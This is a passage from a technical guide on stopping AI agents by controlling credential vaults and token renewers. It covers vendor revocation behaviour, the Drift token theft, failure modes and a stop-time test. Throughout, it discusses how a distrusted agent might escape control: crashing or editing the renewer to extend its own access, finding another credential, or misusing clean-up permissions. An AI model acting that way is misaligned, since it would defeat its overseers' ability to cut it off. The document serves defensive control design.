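The two services respond differently when a developer deletes a credential:

- OpenAI warns that deletion neither revokes the original token with its provider nor stops a running session. Replacing a secret that a sandbox uses doesn't affect sandboxes that already exist. To stop an agent, the developer has to cancel the session and revoke the token at the service that issued it.
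- Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that running sessions check their credentials again periodically, so a deletion takes effect without a restart. It doesn't give the interval, which an operator would need in order to predict the stop time. The session itself continues, and the agent can still use anything that doesn't depend on the vault.

A customer can use either vault and still control renewal, because storing a refresh token is optional. The customer's own program could keep the refresh token and upload a new access token every hour. If that program stopped, the agent's access would end when the current token expired, and the supplier could not renew it. On Anthropic's service, a running session picks up each new token.

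According to Anthropic, a real credential can enter the sandbox if a program there uses a stored secret to request a session token from another service, because the agent receives the token in the reply. Deleting the vault wouldn't cancel that token. Anthropic recommends making such exchanges outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token in the vault.

If the overseers have doubts about the model itself, a vault run by its developer makes them rely on that developer to cut off the model's access. They also can't check how the developer maintains the vault or whether the developer's own AI agents work on the code. They can reduce this dependence by keeping a way to revoke access directly at each service the agent uses, such as GitHub or Google.

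### When the customer runs the broker

Babu argues in *The agentic identity broker pattern* that companies should run the broker themselves. The agent holds only a ticket that lasts minutes and covers one call. For every call, the broker checks the ticket with the company's login system, then calls the outside service with a token it never gives the agent. Once the company closes a departing employee's account, the next ticket fails, even if the outside service is slow to revoke the token.

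Babu says access can be revoked in milliseconds but reports no measurement, and the article promotes a SecureAuth product. The login check also covers only the user, so an agent that misbehaves on behalf of a current employee still passes it. The overseers therefore need a separate off switch for each agent or job. The chain of control now includes the login system, so anyone who can reopen a closed account there can restore access.

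Running the broker in-house can also put it within the agent's reach. Companies often use agents to manage their own servers, and one of those agents might be able to restart the broker or edit its settings. A vault hosted by another company would be harder for the agent to reach. Infisical, which makes a broker called Agent Vault, advises running the agent and the broker on separate machines rather than in two containers on one machine.

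### When AI agents write the broker's code

TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, wanted to use Agent Vault for its internal AI agents, but Agent Vault couldn't read secrets from HashiCorp Vault, where TRM keeps them. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how the company added this feature using Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. This is the company's own account, and no outside party has confirmed it.

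The process had four parts:

1. Before the model wrote any code, Bhinder wrote a test plan based on things a user could do and see, such as viewing secrets copied from HashiCorp Vault.
2. The model built a demonstration that ran against a real HashiCorp Vault after every meaningful change. It sent a call through the broker, replaced the secret, and checked that the new one reached the broker.
3. Several AI reviewers that hadn't written the code looked for faults, with instructions to assume that the work was wrong.
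4. Bhinder made the design decisions and overruled some of the reviewers' suggestions.

The reviewers found a numbering clash in a database update that would have crashed the service at startup. They also found that the broker never checked one of its own tokens when it started, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. They flagged a misleading comment and an unnecessary software dependency as well. Bhinder fixed each problem or recorded why it could stay. By June 2026 the feature had passed its tests, and TRM had submitted it to Agent Vault's maintainers.

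These checks suggest that the broker supplies credentials correctly, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop an agent. Replacing a secret tests whether access continues after a change, but no step in the published demonstration withdraws an agent's permission and confirms that its calls fail. The demonstration also shows the broker holding its own copy of each secret, so an operator who deletes a secret from HashiCorp Vault needs to check that the broker drops its copy too. Bhinder doesn't say which models did the reviewing. If they were closely related to the author, they might have missed the same faults.

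A broker can stay outside the governed system even if an AI model writes its code, as long as the model can't deploy new code. A person should therefore review a fixed version and be the only one able to deploy it. Reviewers can still miss a harmful change, so it helps to keep the code that decides on renewal small enough to read in full.

### The Drift token theft

A renewer that serves many agents may hold a refresh token for every customer and every service, which makes it worth attacking. In 2025, an outside attacker stole tokens used by Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The investigators' reports don't suggest that the chat agent itself misbehaved.

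Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, published the findings of Google and its security company Mandiant. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises Mandiant's later investigation for Salesloft. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows |
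| Later, date not given | The intruder enters Drift's Amazon cloud environment and takes the tokens for customers' accounts |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder exports large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
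| 28 August | Google advises customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
| 5 to 16 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline to secure it |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News. The intruder searched the exported data for more credentials, including Amazon keys and passwords, so some customers had to replace secrets that Drift had never held.

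SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains the theft as a chain of dependencies. Salesloft kept its software deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled the GitHub account could reach the Amazon environment. Customers who connected Drift extended the chain to their own Salesforce accounts, probably without realizing it. As CyberScoop noted, Salesloft hadn't explained by September how the intruder got into GitHub or Amazon. It also hadn't explained why the tokens were in the Amazon environment. Because of these gaps, people outside the investigation can't be sure which safeguard would have stopped the theft.

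Some limits on the store would probably have reduced the damage:

- **Restricting where tokens work.** Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of network addresses. The intruder used others, including exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, those requests would have failed. The intruder would have had to work through Drift's own systems.
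- **Keeping refresh tokens elsewhere.** The first known use of the stolen tokens came 12 days before Salesloft revoked them. If the intruder had been able to copy only two-hour access tokens, each copy would have been useless after two hours. Someone still inside the environment could have taken new ones.
- **Tying tokens to a key in hardware.** Copies would then have been useless away from Drift's own servers.

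Encrypting the store doesn't help much if an attacker takes over the program that decrypts it. agentgateway (2026) suggests judging a broker by how much of its store such an attacker could read. The program's decryption rate can be limited, but the limit has to be high enough for normal work. With 700 customers and two-hour access tokens, the program has to use about 350 refresh tokens an hour, so an attacker working within that limit could collect all 700 in two hours. The limit would still give somebody two hours to notice, and it could be lower if the program decrypted tokens only for customers who are using the service.

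Central storage also sped up parts of the response. Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke each key themselves in the connected service.

Hartman cites a more recent theft, the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to language models. Attackers added credential-stealing code to the published software. Estimates put the theft at more than 300 gigabytes, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities.

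In CB4A's two-part broker, an attacker who takes over the part that decides on requests gets no credentials. But an agent's continued access depends on those decisions, so the attacker could keep approving the agent's requests for as long as they liked.

### When the renewer goes down

If the renewer crashes, the system can fail open, letting agents keep their access without the renewer's approval, or fail closed, ending their access when their current tokens expire. Failing open avoids interrupting agents' work, but overseers then can't stop an agent by refusing renewal, and an agent that can crash the renewer can extend its own access.

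Failing closed can stop many agents at once. How many depends on the length of the outage T, the token lifetime L and the fraction f of that lifetime after which the renewer normally replaces a token. No agent loses access in an outage shorter than (1 − f)L, and all of them do if it lasts as long as L. In between, if the agents' tokens are at random points in their cycles, the share that loses access is

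(T − (1 − f)L) / (fL).

Suppose 500 agents use 15-minute tokens that the renewer replaces after 12 minutes. A three-minute outage cuts off none of them, but a ten-minute outage cuts off about 290, or (10 − 3)/12 = 58 per cent. Many operators would do better to have the renewer replace tokens halfway through their lives, so that the same outage would cut off only a third of the agents. The average stop time would rise from 9 minutes to 11 minutes and 15 seconds, but the worst case would still be 15 minutes.

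Another remedy is to run a second renewer in another location, but both have to follow the same stop orders. If the link between them fails just after the overseers stop an agent at one, the other may keep renewing that agent's access. Each renewer therefore has to deny renewals when it can't read the overseers' latest orders.

CB4A mostly fails closed:

| What is unavailable | CB4A's rule | What happens to an agent already at work |
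|---|---|---|
| The part that decides on requests | no approvals | loses access when its current token expires |
| The part that issues credentials, or the vault | no new credentials | the same |
| The log | no new credentials | the same |
| The service that contacts human approvers | automatic approvals continue, others fail | continues if its requests are low-risk |
| SPIRE, which proves each agent's identity | no new sessions, but existing certificates stay valid | can continue until its certificate expires, an hour by default |

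An agent doing low-risk work can keep going through a long outage of the approval service, unless the overseers change the policy or have set a time limit on automatic approvals.

Hartman expects pressure inside companies to lead staff to find unofficial ways around a broker that fails closed. For example, an engineer whose agents have stopped during an outage might give them a permanent key as a temporary fix. To address this, the draft provides the two-person emergency override, which skips the policy check but still writes to the log, so it presumably can't help if the log has failed. Hartman accepts that whether staff use the official route is a matter for the company's management.

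### Ending a job without leaving it half done

Cutting off access can leave two systems with conflicting records. During the Drift investigation, Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's connections, including those of its main product, where Mandiant later found no evidence of compromise beyond limited reconnaissance. Both systems kept running, but changes in one no longer reached the other. Before reconnecting a customer, Salesloft's staff had to help reconcile the two sets of records.

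An operator can reduce this damage by allowing a short period at the end of a job for clean-up actions only. Suppose the agent that copies invoices has permission until 11:00. At 11:00 the renewer replaces that permission with a five-minute one that lets the agent save the number of the last invoice it copied, cancel an unfinished batch and release any records it has locked, but not read or copy more invoices. The renewer grants this period once per job and never extends it, so ordinary work still stops at 11:00 and all access ends by 11:05.

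The clean-up permission needs checking too. Unless it is limited to batches that the same job created, the agent could use it to cancel other people's batches and delete their work. It also must not let the agent start jobs, issue credentials or write instructions that another agent will follow.

If the overseers are stopping an agent because they distrust it, they shouldn't give it five minutes to tidy up. A separate program can do the clean-up using the job's log. It's even better if unfinished work cancels itself. Many databases undo a group of changes if the connection closes before the final confirmation, and a payment system can reserve money and release it unless somebody confirms the payment within an hour.

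### Testing the stop time

The online guide *Credential & token boundaries* recommends practising revocation regularly, because a procedure that nobody has used tends to fail under pressure. The same applies to stopping renewal. An operator can test it on a copy of the agent that works with harmless data:

1. Write down the predicted stop time, and list the agent's existing tokens, keys, accounts, sessions and scheduled jobs.
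2. Give the agent an ordinary task that includes a harmless read from the service every 30 seconds.
3. Just after a renewal, tell the renewer to stop, using the same switch as in a real emergency. Don't tell the agent, because an agent that stops when told to would hide a fault.
4. Use the service's log to find the last call that succeeded and the first that failed.
5. Check every issuer's log for new credentials, and repeat the list from step 1.
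6. Keep watching for longer than the longest-lived credential the agent could have obtained, and past the next run of any scheduled job.

Suppose the agent's tokens last 15 minutes. The renewer issues one at 14:00 and would normally issue the next at 14:12, but the operator turns off renewal at 14:01. The current token expires at 14:15, and the service may accept it for up to five more minutes to allow for clock differences. The predicted stop time is therefore 14 to 19 minutes.

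| What the logs show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The last success is at 14:16:00 and calls fail from 14:16:30, with no new credentials | the service allows a minute or so for clock differences | record a stop time of 15 to 15½ minutes |
| Calls with the same token succeed until 15:40 | the service checks the token only when a connection opens, or reuses an old approval | make it check every call, or count the delay in the stop time |
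| Calls fail at 14:16, then succeed from 14:31 with a new token | the agent has a renewal path | find out who issued the token and on whose request |
| A new token appears at 14:12 and calls never fail | the switch didn't work, or a second renewer is running | find the renewer that issued it |
| Calls fail at 14:06 | something else stopped the agent | fix that and repeat the test |

Test calls made every 30 seconds show only that access ended somewhere between the last success and the first failure. That is precise enough for 15-minute tokens, but a broker with a predicted stop time of 95 seconds needs a test call every few seconds.

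The operator should also run the test with the renewer disconnected instead of switched off. If the system fails closed, both tests should give the same result. If the agent lasts longer with the renewer disconnected, something is renewing its access automatically during outages.

One successful run proves little, because an agent may look for another credential in only some runs. If it does so with probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 clean runs, p could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and after 100 it could be as high as 3 per cent. These limits apply only to the tasks and the model that the operator tested. A new model may look harder for another credential, so the operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, the renewer or the agent's permissions.
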